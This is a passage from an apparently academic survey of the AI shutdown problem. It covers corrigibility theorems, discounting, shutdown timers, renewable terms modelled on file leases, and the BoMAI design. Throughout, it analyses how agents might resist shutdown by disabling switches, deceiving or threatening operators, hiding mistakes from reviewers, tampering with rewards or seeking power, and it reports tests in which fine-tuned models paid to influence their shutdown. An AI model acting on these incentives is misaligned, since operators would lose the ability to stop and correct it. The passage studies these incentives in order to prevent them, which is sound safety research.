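Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, presents an impossibility result that seems to rule out impatience as an escape. Proposition 1 concerns agents that see only part of their situation and maximize a discounted sum of rewards, for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. The environment contains three special elements:

- an action that switches the agent off, after which it gets zero reward forever;
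- an action that tampers with the reward signal, so that every later reward equals a constant more than twice the highest genuine reward;
- catastrophic states that people want to avoid but that pay the agent a small positive reward.

The proposition is that no single reward function can meet all five requirements set by Soares and colleagues in every environment with these elements. The proof has three parts, which depend on γ in different ways.

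The proposition's claim about resisting shutdown holds at any γ. Switching off is worth zero, so the agent will continue if continuing is worth more than zero, and the reward at the current step can be enough to make it so. Designers could make continuing worth less than zero once someone has requested a shutdown, but an agent with any concern for later steps might then try to prevent the request. An agent with γ = 0, which the proposition leaves out, would have no reason to prevent it.

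The tampering result is less robust. Nayebi's calculation includes the higher reward from the moment of tampering, although in the proposition tampering replaces only subsequent rewards. The difference matters for impatient agents. Suppose the best genuine reward is 1 per step, the reward after tampering is 2.1, and the agent earns nothing during the step in which it tampers. At γ = 0.9, tampering is worth 18.9 and honest work 10. At γ = 0.3, tampering is worth 0.9 and honest work about 1.4, so the agent never tampers. If only subsequent rewards are replaced, the stated assumptions guarantee tampering only for γ of at least 0.5.

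In the last part of the proof, Nayebi adds a resource that the agent can reach only by passing through a catastrophic state. The resource gives half as much reward as tampering, which is still more than any genuine reward. Nayebi concludes that an optimal agent must head for it. This follows only if tampering is unavailable, since tampering would give twice the reward, and if the agent values future reward enough to make the detour worthwhile. With the numbers above, the resource gives a reward of 1.05 per step. If the agent reaches it after two steps with almost no reward, the detour is worthwhile only for γ above about 0.98.

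These gaps limit the proof as written, but the impossibility still holds if the environment may offer rewards of any size. For γ = 0.1, a tampering reward of more than 10 per step makes the agent tamper, and one of more than 200 makes the two-step detour worthwhile. The order of choices matters, as in the version of partial synchrony where the adversary sets the delay limit after seeing the protocol. Whatever γ designers choose, some environment has rewards large enough to make the agent tamper or take the detour, unless they can first cap the rewards that any environment offers and then choose a small enough γ to remove both incentives.

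Unlike discounting, a fixed planning horizon prevents any reward beyond it from affecting the agent's choice, however large the reward is. Rewards within the horizon still can, so an agent that plans three steps ahead may well take the two-step detour. Nayebi splits the reward into ranked parts, with deference to people at the top and the task at the bottom, rather than relying on impatience, and proves bounds on failure over a fixed number of steps.

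### What the theorems assume about beliefs and requests

Thorstad argues that the theorems leave out a factor more basic than patience, which is whether anyone has asked the agent to shut down. The First Theorem describes what an agent wants when nobody has asked. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting but still drop it on command. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier moment to Thornley's setting, when a person may ask the agent to shut down before it chooses what to do about the button.

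If a shutdown request convinces the agent that continuing to run would end badly, all six of Thornley's conditions can still hold, but the theorem no longer implies that the agent will resist. If the agent cares about respecting requests, it objects to preventing a button press that someone has requested, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

Thornley considered training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but doubts that this would give enough assurance. An agent can interfere in many ways, such as misleading people, hiding behavior they would object to, building a decoy button, or creating versions of itself that ignore the button. The trained aversion might cover only the methods that came up in training, or be too weak to withstand an unusually attractive opportunity. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent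 is otherwise inclined to ignore urgent requests and cause a catastrophe, and that Thornley assumes this without arguing for it.

A short horizon weakens one of Thorstad's reasons for expecting compliance. A warning that continuing will cause harm gives an agent reason to stop only if the agent cares about the time when the harm would occur. At γ = 0.5, a loss of 1,000 units in twenty steps counts for about 0.001 today. Discounting this steeply gives the agent little reason to resist a distant shutdown, but it also means that preventing a distant disaster is little reason to accept being shut down. A short horizon doesn't weaken respect for the request itself as a reason to comply, because the agent would be disobeying now.

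Thorstad also rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. Under that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. Current systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases reliably, though not perfectly. The criticism seems right, and Krakovna and Kramar list the assumption among those that need further study. It undermines their estimate of how many agents would avoid shutdown, whatever the discount factor. Thorstad grants that current training may include too few shutdown requests, but the theorem does not show this.

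### Giving up Completeness instead of patience

Thornley favors a different escape, which drops Completeness and leaves the agent's patience unchanged. The agent has preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). Between trajectories of different lengths, it has a preferential gap rather than indifference. If an agent is indifferent between two options, slightly improving one makes the agent prefer it, but a slight improvement need not create a preference when the agent has a preferential gap between them.

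A fact-finding agent of this kind can lack a preference between the short run and the long run in all 36 pairs. The proof of the Third Theorem also fails for it. The agent prefers ⟨4, 8⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩ as before, but it has no preference between either of them and ⟨5, shutdown⟩ if the lengths differ, so the proof cannot apply transitivity. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* explains that the agent's preferences within each length can make it useful, while its lack of preference between lengths should plausibly keep it from spending resources to change when it shuts down.

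In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of agents towards this pattern. Some were small game-playing agents that collect coins on a grid, and the others were two fine-tuned language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward function penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random. They scored agents on neutrality, which is how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths, and on usefulness, which is how well it does compared with the best possible result for the length it chose.

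*Towards Shutdownable Agents* puts the usefulness of the game-playing agents 11% or 18% above that of conventionally trained ones, depending on the training algorithm. The language models came close to the maximum. In a test unlike their training, the models could pay a cost to influence when they shut down:

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
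| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

This is a large effect for situations that the training did not cover, but it falls short of the theory, in which an agent would give up nothing to influence its shutdown. A model that chooses at random among its options and gives something up in 23% to 30% of cases would often interfere with its shutdown over a long deployment.

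Thorstad objects that the usefulness score hides a loss of performance. In one example grid, an agent can collect 1 coin in two steps, or press a button that extends the game to five steps and collect 100. A conventional agent presses the button and gets 100 coins. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5, yet its usefulness score is perfect because it always collects as many coins as possible for the length of the game. Adding coins to the longer game can widen this gap without limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

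Some of this loss is deliberate, since an agent that extends its own run whenever it would benefit is the kind of agent that resists shutdown. The loss is still a real drawback when the user would want the agent to run longer. A short horizon has a different drawback, because an impatient agent neglects later rewards even when nobody plans to shut it down. An agent that satisfies POST can plan to the last step of a run of any given length, but it has no basis for judging how long the run should be, so someone else has to decide that.

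## Discounting, deadlines and shutdown timers

Thornley's Third Theorem shows that an agent with even minimal patience will sometimes make sacrifices to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed, but not how large those sacrifices will be. Their size depends on how designers limit the agent's concern for the future. Designers could discount later rewards, set a fixed deadline after which nothing counts, or give the agent a fixed-length window that moves forward as the agent runs.

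### The price of staying on

Suppose an agent earns a reward of *r* at every step while it runs, and nothing once it is off. It expects a shutdown at the next step, and it can act now to lower the chance of that shutdown by *q*. If it succeeds, it keeps the reward of the next step, the one after, and so on up to the last step it cares about, which is *H* steps away. A reward *k* steps away counts for γᵏ of its full value, so the most the agent will pay now is

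*q* · *r* · (γ + γ² + … + γ^*H*).

With no deadline, the sum in brackets equals γ/(1 − γ). If *r* = 1 and the agent can fully prevent an otherwise certain shutdown (*q* = 1), it will give up as much as 1 unit of reward to do so at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agent willing to give up eleven times as much.

Interfering often takes time away from the task. If the agent loses exactly one step of work, *r* cancels out, and the agent interferes whenever *q*γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 1. It is then worthwhile for the agent to prevent an otherwise certain shutdown at any γ above 0.5, and to lower the chance of shutdown by 10 percentage points at any γ above about 0.91.

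The formula assumes that the agent faces no further threat after surviving the next step. If every later step also carries a 10% chance of shutdown, an agent with γ = 0.99 will give up only about 9.1 in reward to survive the next step, because it will probably not last long afterward. It would still give up as much as 99 for a measure that removed all the threats, such as cutting the wire to the switch.

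A deadline makes the most difference to patient agents. Ten steps before its deadline, an agent with γ = 0.99 will accept a loss of at most 9.5, compared with 99 if it had no deadline. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the limit falls only from 9 to 5.9.

### How the price changes as the agent runs

The table shows the most reward each agent would give up, at different moments, to avoid a shutdown that is certain to happen at the next step. Each agent receives a reward of 1 per step. Agents with a deadline or a window do not discount the steps they care about.

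| Current step | Discounting at γ = 0.9 | Deadline at step 10 | Moving ten-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Only the fixed deadline makes the incentive to resist shutdown go away. An agent with a fixed deadline is also easy to misjudge. Operators who test it at step 9 will find that it gives up almost nothing to stay on, although it would have given up ten times as much at the start.

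Discounting can also mislead operators who plan a shutdown well in advance. In the earlier example of a shutdown planned for step 20, the agent loses 1 unit of reward by disabling its switch. With γ = 0.8, the rewards at stake are worth less than that at the outset, slightly more than 1 unit by step 13, and 4 units at step 19. If the agent can still reach the switch at step 19, it will disable it then. It can plan this from the beginning, and it prefers to wait because it discounts a later loss more heavily. If an agent can reach its switch until the last step before shutdown, discounting prevents interference only if disabling the switch at that step would lose it at least γ/(1 − γ). For a loss of 1 unit, γ would have to be 0.5 or lower.

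An agent with a deadline at step 10 has no such plan. A shutdown at step 20 doesn't reduce what the agent can achieve by its deadline, however close the shutdown gets.

### Which bounds are stable

An agent is time-consistent if the plan it considers best now will still seem best when the time comes to carry it out. A time-inconsistent agent has a reason to restrict its own future choices or modify itself, so designers can't assume that the bound they set on its planning horizon will last.

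Exponential discounting is time-consistent because a given delay always reduces a reward by the same proportion. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can have 10 units at step 20 or 12 units at step 22. The extra two steps multiply the larger reward by 0.81, so it is worth only 9.72 units at step 20. The agent therefore prefers the 10 units whether it chooses at step 0 or at step 20.

Economists derive exponential discounting from stationarity, the condition that the ranking of two rewards at different dates does not change if both dates move by the same amount. Callender (2023) points out in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* that stationarity has little intuitive appeal as a norm in its own right, and tries to derive it from two more basic normative premises. Designers of agents have a practical reason to want stationarity even if rationality does not require it, because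 an agent that discounts exponentially does not disagree with its later self.

Other ways of weighting rewards by their delay do lead to disagreement. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* gives the example of a man who in 2008 expects a large bonus in 2010. He plans to spread the spending over 2010 and 2011, because two and three years away seem much the same to him. When 2010 arrives, he values the present far more than any later year, so he wants to spend the whole bonus at once.

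A fixed deadline avoids this problem, even though it is not exponential, because its weights depend on the date of a reward rather than the delay until it. An agent with a deadline at step 10 gives step 9 full weight and step 11 none, whether it is deciding at step 0 or step 8. It violates stationarity, since it becomes indifferent between two rewards when both are moved past the deadline, but it never reverses a plan. Nor does an agent with any other fixed schedule of weights, as long as it knows what time it is.

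A moving window bases the weights on delay, giving full weight to outcomes up to ten steps ahead and none to later ones. Suppose that at step 5 the agent will be offered 1 unit immediately in return for losing 100 units at step 15. At step 0 it plans to accept, because step 15 lies outside its window, but at step 5 it refuses, because the window now includes step 15.

The same reversal affects shutdown. An agent with a moving window ignores a distant shutdown at first but later uses resources to prevent it. If the agent could rewrite itself at step 0, it would fix its deadline at step 10, so that its later self used no resources on the steps after that. It has no reason to lengthen its window, because the additional steps are worth nothing to it now.

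This is mildly reassuring, because the agent's incentive is to modify itself toward a stricter bound. But an agent that cannot rewrite itself, or never considers it, always stands to lose a full planning window of reward if it is shut down. Time-consistency doesn't guarantee good behavior either. An agent with γ = 0.99 is time-consistent and will sacrifice up to 99 units of reward at every step to avoid shutdown.

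### How a shutdown timer works

An agent with a fixed deadline is indifferent to everything once the deadline passes, so it might stop or it might keep doing whatever it was doing. The researcher known as davidad, who has led a program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes giving the agent a reason to stop. *A list of core AI safety problems* (davidad, 2023) recommends building a shutdown timer into AI systems instead of a shutdown button.

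The timer is made of time-bounded rewards, each consisting of a rule for scoring the agent's behavior and the number of steps it applies for. Designers can join two of them in sequence. For example, a laundry robot could earn rewards for folding during its first ten steps and be scored by a different rule on the eleventh. The agent's total reward is the sum of the two parts. Because each rule applies at fixed times, the combined reward is time-consistent.

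The robot's choice of action must depend on how many steps are left, since the best action with eight steps left may be a bad one with two left. Standard learning methods can handle this if the designers supply the current step as an input. The calculation works backwards from the end, where the value of future reward is 0. For example, the value of a situation with three steps left is the highest total the robot can get by adding the immediate reward to the value of the next situation with two steps left.

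To build the timer, designers need to know the lowest and highest reward the agent can get per step of the task. If these are *a* and *b* and the task lasts *T* steps, the total task rewards of any two runs can differ by at most *D* = *T*(*b* − *a*). After the task, the designers add one step in which the agent loses *C* × *D* unless it is already off, where *C* is greater than 1. If the laundry robot gets between 0 and 1 for each of its ten steps, *D* is 10. With *C* = 100, the penalty for still running at the end is 1,000.

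An optimal agent then shuts down in time with probability at least 1 − 1/*C*, provided that some way of acting is certain to achieve this. The proof compares the optimal agent with one that takes no chances:

1. Let *p* be the probability that the optimal agent is off in time. It earns at most *T**b* from the task and expects to lose (1 − *p*)*CD* to the penalty.
2. An agent that is certain to be off in time loses nothing to the penalty and earns at least *T**a* from the task.
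3. The optimal agent does at least as well, so *T**b* − (1 − *p*)*CD* ≥ *T**a*. This means that (1 − *p*)*CD* is at most *T**b* − *T**a*, which is *D*.
4. Dividing by *CD* gives 1 − *p* ≤ 1/*C*.

For the laundry robot, the probability is at least 99%. The robot would still accept a 0.4% chance of missing the deadline if folding until the last moment earned it 5 more units, because the expected penalty would be only 4.

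### What the proof assumes

The argument also works when no way of shutting down is certain to succeed. If the most reliable one fails with probability ε, the same steps show that the optimal agent fails to shut down with probability at most ε + 1/*C*. For a robot with *C* = 100 whose off-switch jams once in 200 attempts, the limit rises from 1% to 1.5%.

The agent need not be exactly optimal either. If its expected total falls short of the optimum by δ, the limit on its failure probability rises by δ/(*CD*). A laundry robot that falls 10 units short would miss its deadline at most 2% of the time, if its switch is reliable. But the shortfall must stay small in the situations the agent meets. In a situation unlike its training, an agent may fall so far short that the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

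One way this could happen is an inner alignment failure, in which training produces an agent that pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. In davidad's account, the timer is part of the score that designers use to select the agent's behavior, and no reward depends on what happens after the timer expires. An agent that pursues this reward therefore has no reason to get around the timer or persuade people to remove it. The remaining danger is an inner alignment failure, which davidad wants to rule out by formal verification, a mathematical proof that the agent's behavior meets a specification. Nobody has done this for an AI system that acts in the open world, and the proof's reliability would depend on the accuracy of its model of the world.

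Designers cannot make the guarantee as strong as they like by choosing an enormous *C*. Suppose the laundry robot has a 2% doubt that its own shutdown will work. At *C* = 100, this doubt lowers its expected score by 20 units, twice as much as it can gain from the whole task. If its operators could reliably switch it off right away, it would prefer that to doing the laundry and would have a reason to provoke them into it. Otherwise it might spend its ten steps making its shutdown more certain. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad recommends a remedy for a more general form of this problem. An agent in an uncertain world can always make a desired outcome more likely by gaining power, so the remedy is to cap the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%, so that the agent gains nothing from raising the probability further.

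### Why a timer is not a button

An agent can influence the people who decide whether to press a shutdown button. A timer avoids this problem because the deadline arrives at step 10 whatever the agent does. Tampering with its clock would not help the agent, because the result would incur a large penalty under its current goals.

A timer also doesn't adjust to what people want before it runs out. If the operators discover at step 3 that the robot is shredding the laundry, it may resist being stopped, because it still has seven steps of reward to lose. The timer solves an easier problem than corrigibility, since it fails two of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent: it gives the robot no incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, and it doesn't remove the incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.

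The incentive to resist is at least limited, and it shrinks as time runs out. Suppose the robot earns 1 unit per minute, and its operators may press a button two minutes from now. The robot can spend those two minutes disabling the button instead of folding. With ten minutes left, it gives up 2 units to protect 8, so it disables the button if the chance of a press is above 25%. With six minutes left, the chance must be above 50%, and with four minutes or fewer, disabling the button is never worthwhile. A robot with 1,002 minutes left and no discounting would disable the button if the chance of a press were above 0.2%.

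The same reasoning applies to more ambitious ways of gaining control. davidad argues that an agent under a timer benefits from seeking power only if the gains come within a short time, so the enormous gains it could make in the distant future don't count. This argument is strongest if the agent needs longer than its deadline to gain control of anything important. A faster agent may succeed in time, and it could also have reasons to affect what happens after the deadline if it can trade with longer-lived agents, can build successors or doubts its clock.

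### Stopping unless someone extends the run

Short timers can give people some of the control that a shutdown button would. The agent runs for one term and stops, and people review what it did before deciding whether to start another. According to *A list of core AI safety problems*, the purpose of the timer is to let people change course periodically. This depends on the agent not harming them so badly during a term that they can no longer decide, which is why davidad combines the timer with a specification of what counts as a catastrophe.

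*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad's early draft of a plan, describes this pattern at two levels. Top-level agents would run for days, and human operators would decide whether to deploy them again. These agents would hand most tasks to narrower agents with much shorter terms and decide whether to renew those terms. People would therefore review the system only every few days, however short the narrower agents' terms were. In 2024 davidad described the draft as largely outdated by a later program, Safeguarded AI, which keeps the timer.

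Renewing an agent's term moves its deadline forward, but only when people choose to renew it. With ten-step terms and a reward of 1 per step, the most reward the agent will give up to keep running falls from 10 at the start of a term to 0 at the end. It returns to 10 only if someone starts a new term. With a ten-step planning window, the agent's horizon moves forward at every step without anyone's approval.

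This works only if the agent does not care about being renewed. If it counts the next term's rewards, a refusal to renew amounts to a shutdown. At γ = 1, the agent would give up to 3 units of reward to raise the chance of another ten-step term by 30 percentage points, and hiding a mistake from the reviewers might require a much smaller sacrifice. Thornley's First Theorem would then apply to the renewal decision as it does to the shutdown button.

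Whether the agent cares about renewal depends on how designers train it. davidad accepts the stop-by-default pattern only if the pause interrupts the training signal. If rewards earned after a renewal also reinforce what the agent did before the renewal, training will favor behavior that leads to renewal. Interrupting the signal removes this direct pressure, but operators who repeatedly renew the agents that impress them may still select for agents that are good at impressing them.

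An agent that is indifferent to renewal has no reason to leave its work ready for the next term. The laundry robot may leave half the shirts on the floor at step 10 unless tidiness earns a reward within the term. For a longer project, the designers have to include the quality of the handover in each term's reward and judge it before they know how the project will turn out.

If people lose confidence in an agent at a random moment and cannot stop it early, it keeps running for half a term on average and a full term at worst. Ten-minute terms shorten this delay but require 48 renewal decisions in an eight-hour day, and reviewers may start to approve renewals without looking.

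### Leases in distributed computing

Distributed computing has used expiry in a similar way since the 1980s. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. Local copies save time, but a workstation may keep using its copy after someone else has changed the file. Their solution is a lease, a contract that gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server blocks any change to the file without that workstation's approval.

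In their example, a workstation opens a typesetting program and receives a lease of 10 seconds. If it opens the program again 5 seconds later, it can use its own copy without checking with the server. Once the lease expires, it has to check first. If someone wants to install a new version, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. A workstation that has crashed or lost its connection cannot answer, so the server waits until that workstation's lease expires and then installs the new version. The failure delays the installation by at most 10 seconds, and no workstation treats the old version as current after the new one is installed.

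To recover safely from a crash, the server needs to have stored only the length of the longest lease it granted. After restarting, it delays all changes for that long, so that every old lease expires first, including any it has no record of.

The alternatives Gray and Cheriton discuss resemble other ways of controlling an agent. An early version of the Andrew file system in effect used leases of zero length. Workstations checked with the server every time they used a file, which overloaded it. An agent that asks permission before every action would burden its operators in the same way. The later version of Andrew in effect used leases that never expire and relied on the server to notify workstations of changes. If a notification could not get through, the server still allowed the change, and the workstation might use outdated data for up to ten minutes, until its next check. A shutdown button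 has the same weakness, because the agent keeps running if the signal never arrives.

From a recorded sample of file use, Gray and Cheriton calculated that a 10-second lease would reduce the server's total traffic by 27% compared with checking every time. Traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire. These figures come from one workstation recompiling one program, and they depend on workstations reading files far more often than anyone changes them. The comparable condition for an agent is that reviewers nearly always approve the next term, so that a routine check is enough. Human review is also far slower and more expensive than a message to a server, so terms for agents would have to be longer.

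For files that many workstations share, the server can renew all the leases together at regular intervals. To change such a file, the server leaves it out of the next renewal and waits for the existing leases on it to expire, without needing to contact any workstation. Operators can likewise stop an agent under a renewal scheme by doing nothing until its term runs out.

### Why leases need good clocks

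A lease protects the data only if it ends at roughly the same time on the server and the workstation. A workstation whose clock runs at 80% of the correct speed will treat a 10-second lease as valid for 12.5 seconds, and in the last 2.5 seconds it may use a file that the server has already changed. A server clock that runs too fast causes the same error. The opposite faults are harmless. A workstation with a fast clock, for example, only has to renew its lease sooner.

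Gray and Cheriton therefore require clocks whose drift has a known limit, and they shorten the lease on the workstation's side to allow for message delay and clock error. They consider bad clocks much less common than crashes and lost messages, and easy to detect if the computers include the time in their messages. Operators could likewise allow for error by having the agent stop a little before its term ends and assuming it may still be active until a little after.

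The table lists the consequences of each kind of failure. The right-hand column assumes an agent that stops by default and does not care about renewal.

| Failure | File lease | Agent on a renewable term |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive late or not at all | changes to the file wait | the agent stops and work waits |
| Holder's clock runs fast | extra messages | the agent stops early |
| Holder's clock runs slow | use of outdated data | the agent runs past its term |
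| Holder ignores the expiry | use of outdated data | the agent runs on |

### How close renewal comes to partial synchrony

A renewable term is a closer parallel to partial synchrony than a short planning horizon is. If an agent's horizon is longer than its designers believed, the agent starts to resist shutdown, so the false assumption directly causes the harm. If operators lose contact with an agent on a renewable term, they lose only its work. Similarly, late messages only delay the consensus protocol of Dwork and colleagues.

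The parallel is weaker for clocks. The 1988 protocol never violates agreement, whatever the timing, whereas a lease can fail if a single clock runs slow. Leases therefore tolerate late messages, as an indulgent protocol does, but need accurate clocks, much as a synchronous protocol needs its timing assumptions to hold. This may be acceptable, because engineers can keep a clock accurate far more easily than they can guarantee message delivery within a set time.

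Renewal also changes the requirement, whereas partial synchrony leaves it unchanged. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down on request, but an agent on a renewable term only has to be off when the term ends. Designers similarly changed the requirement for atomic commit, which no indulgent protocol can solve in its original form. How much the change matters depends on how much damage the agent can do in one term.

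The greatest difference is that an agent that values its own continued operation, unlike a workstation, gains by keeping an expired lease. Gray and Cheriton assume that workstations stop using a lease when it expires, and their guarantee does not cover workstations that behave arbitrarily. The protocols of Dwork and colleagues can tolerate some machines that behave arbitrarily because the others outvote them, but a single agent with an internal timer has no others to outvote it.

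Operators can enforce the deadline from outside the agent, so that they don't have to rely on its cooperation. They could issue access keys and computing time that expire after ten minutes by their own clock. The agent would then lose both on time, even if its internal clock ran slow or it didn't agree that its term was over. This protection covers only resources that the operators control, so an agent that has obtained computing power elsewhere during its term can keep running.

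## Safety guarantees that hold only in the long run

A shutdown timer takes effect at a known moment. Other designs come with a proof that the agent will eventually become safe, but the proof doesn't establish when. This resembles partial synchrony, where nobody knows when the network will become reliable. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives the most complete example, an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world under a vast number of hypotheses, but its theorems clarify what eventual safety means.

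### An agent in a sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent tries to maximize only the current episode's total reward. When the operator presses the button that opens the door, the remaining steps get a reward of 0 and the episode ends before the door opens. The next episode starts when an operator is back inside and the door has locked again.

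Suppose the operator asks for a plan for cancer research. The agent could try to persuade the operator to do something in the outside world that would give it control over its own rewards. But the operator can't act there until the episode is over, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed. Cohen and colleagues call an agent unambitious if influencing the outside world does not help it achieve its goal.

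Cohen and colleagues' safety theorem covers only the agent's interest in the outside world, so the agent can still have reasons to resist being stopped. In a 100-step episode with a reward of 1 per step, the agent loses 60 units if the operator opens the door after step 40, which gives it a reason to persuade the operator to stay. It may also give convincing but wrong answers, or threaten the operator. Cohen and colleagues expect that people can correct wrong answers by trial and error, and argue that an operator could defeat most threats by doing nothing after leaving.

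### How the agent plans and learns

BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from. It considers a huge class of world-models, which are programs that predict the next reply and reward from everything that has happened so far. Each model starts with a certain weight, called its prior, and gains or loses weight by Bayes' rule depending on how well it predicts. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. The agent picks the world-model that currently has the most weight.
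2. It estimates how much it would learn if a human mentor chose all the actions in this episode.
3. It multiplies this estimate by a constant η, which the designers set, and lets the mentor take over with that probability (or with certainty if the result exceeds 1).
4. Otherwise it follows the plan that earns the most reward in this episode according to the chosen model.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent relies on its mentor less and less. If we square the probability of a mentor episode and add up the squares over all episodes, the expected total is at most

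η · Ent(*w*) / (*w*(π) · *w*(μ)).

Ent(*w*) measures the agent's initial uncertainty, and *w*(π) and *w*(μ) are the prior weights of the mentor's actual way of acting and of the true world-model. The total is finite because the agent starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. If the bound were 50, the expected number of episodes with a mentor probability of at least 10% would be at most 5,000, since each adds at least 0.1², or 0.01, to the total. The agent might still need its mentor forever, at a falling rate, because the probabilities can add up to more than any limit even when their squares have a finite sum. This happens with 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose squares add up to about 1.6.

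The agent also becomes at least as good as its mentor at earning reward. For any positive margin, with probability 1, the agent's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. This is because the chosen model eventually predicts the results of both the agent's plan and the mentor's actions accurately, and the agent picks the plan that ranks highest under that model. The proof assumes that the possibilities the agent considers include the true world-model and the mentor's way of acting.

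### Two world-models that fit the same evidence

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), an earlier version of the work, shows how such an agent could still become dangerous. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator types, while in another it is the number that the computer's memory holds, a year later, for that step. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But an agent that believes the second model has a reason to use the operator to start a process outside that would gain power and change the stored number to the maximum within the year.

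This agent cares only about the reward of the current episode, so the limit on its goals still holds. That limit determines which rewards count, but not how far ahead the agent will look for ways to influence them. Whether a myopic agent ignores the distant future therefore depends on when it believes its rewards become final.

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode influence. The first of the two models is benign and the second is not. (The exact definition refers to the real-world quantity that the model's reward tracks. A model that tracks nothing recognizable also counts as non-benign, although it may be harmless.)

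### The safety theorem

The design favors benign models by penalizing memory use. During an episode, a world-model can use only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes it has unlimited memory but cannot output rewards. A model can therefore catch up on outside events between episodes without penalty, but if its rewards depend on those events, it has to fit them into the ℓ cells.

A model's prior weight is proportional to β^Space / (*S*² · *N*), where *S* is the number of internal states of its program, *N* is the number of programs with that many states, and Space is ℓ + log₂ *S*. The constant β lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller β penalizes memory more heavily.

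The theorem further assumes that, with probability 1, every non-benign model that predicts accurately enough from some episode onward uses more space than the true world-model μ. Cohen and colleagues call this the Space Requirements Assumption. Under it, as β approaches 0, the probability that there is some episode *i*₀ after which the agent's chosen model is always benign approaches 1.

The proof combines three facts:

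1. A small β gives the true model a large head start over all the models that use more space. If its prior weight is 1,000 times their combined weight, the chance that any of them ever overtakes it is at most 1 in 1,000.
2. From some episode onward, the chosen model predicts accurately.
3. By assumption, an accurate non-benign model uses more space than the true one. The head start has probably excluded all such models, so the chosen model must be benign.

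Only the second fact takes time to become true. The head start works from the first episode, but the assumption covers only accurate models, and the chosen model may be inaccurate early on. The agent could then give the most weight to a small, crude model in which outside events affect the reward, and plan with it. As the agent learns, it may go through a long series of increasingly accurate models, and the theorem allows any of them to be non-benign until the predictions are accurate enough.

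The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simple control tasks on a public leaderboard and noted the smallest neural network that scored above the median on each. These networks had layers 8 to 24 units wide for tasks with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units wide for the two tasks with 24 variables. This suggests that larger environments take more memory to model. But the comparison is between different tasks, whereas the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room. Cohen and colleagues present the result only as preliminary support.

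The theorem has also changed since the 2019 version, which relied on four assumptions, penalized computation time instead of memory, and sometimes required the operator to take a drug that erased the memory of the episode. According to an update to the researchers' discussion post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the published version has a completely different prior and no longer needs the drug. The newer theorem is weaker in one way, because it guarantees eventual benignity only with a probability that approaches 1 as β shrinks, whereas the older one guaranteed it with probability 1 once β was small enough.

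### How many unsafe episodes there could be

If the theorem's conclusion holds, the number of episodes with a non-benign model is finite, but it could be ten or ten billion. No bound on it seems to be known, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can offer only informal claims about the period before the agent is almost certainly unambitious. Their explicit formula limits how often the agent needs its mentor, but not how often it plans with a non-benign model.

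The informal argument is that the agent will soon notice that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for crude models but less convincing for the model that reads the reward from memory a year later. That model also predicts zeros after the door opens, unless somebody edits the memory, so experience with the door can't rule it out.

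One possible source of a bound is a convergence rate, meaning a proof that the chosen model becomes accurate within a certain number of episodes. Any such rate would probably depend on the prior weight of the true model, which nobody knows and which could be extremely small. Lowering β to make the agent safer would also make the rate worse. If the true model needed a Space of only 100, cutting β from 1/2 to 1/4 would reduce its prior weight by a factor of more than 10²⁹. The bound on mentor episodes grows as that weight shrinks, and Cohen and colleagues name slower learning as the drawback of a low β.

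The mentor could also choose the actions during the dangerous period, when it would then not matter which model the agent believes. Cohen and colleagues note that a high enough η would keep a human in charge of every episode until the agent had ruled out the dangerous models. But the required value depends on how the real environment behaves, and they had made no progress on working it out.

A stronger assumption would remove the delay. If every dangerous model, accurate or not, used more memory than the true one, the head start would probably exclude all of them from the first episode onward. But this assumption is hard to believe, because a rough model of the outside world may take less memory than an exact model of the room.

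### Agents that do not learn to avoid interruptions

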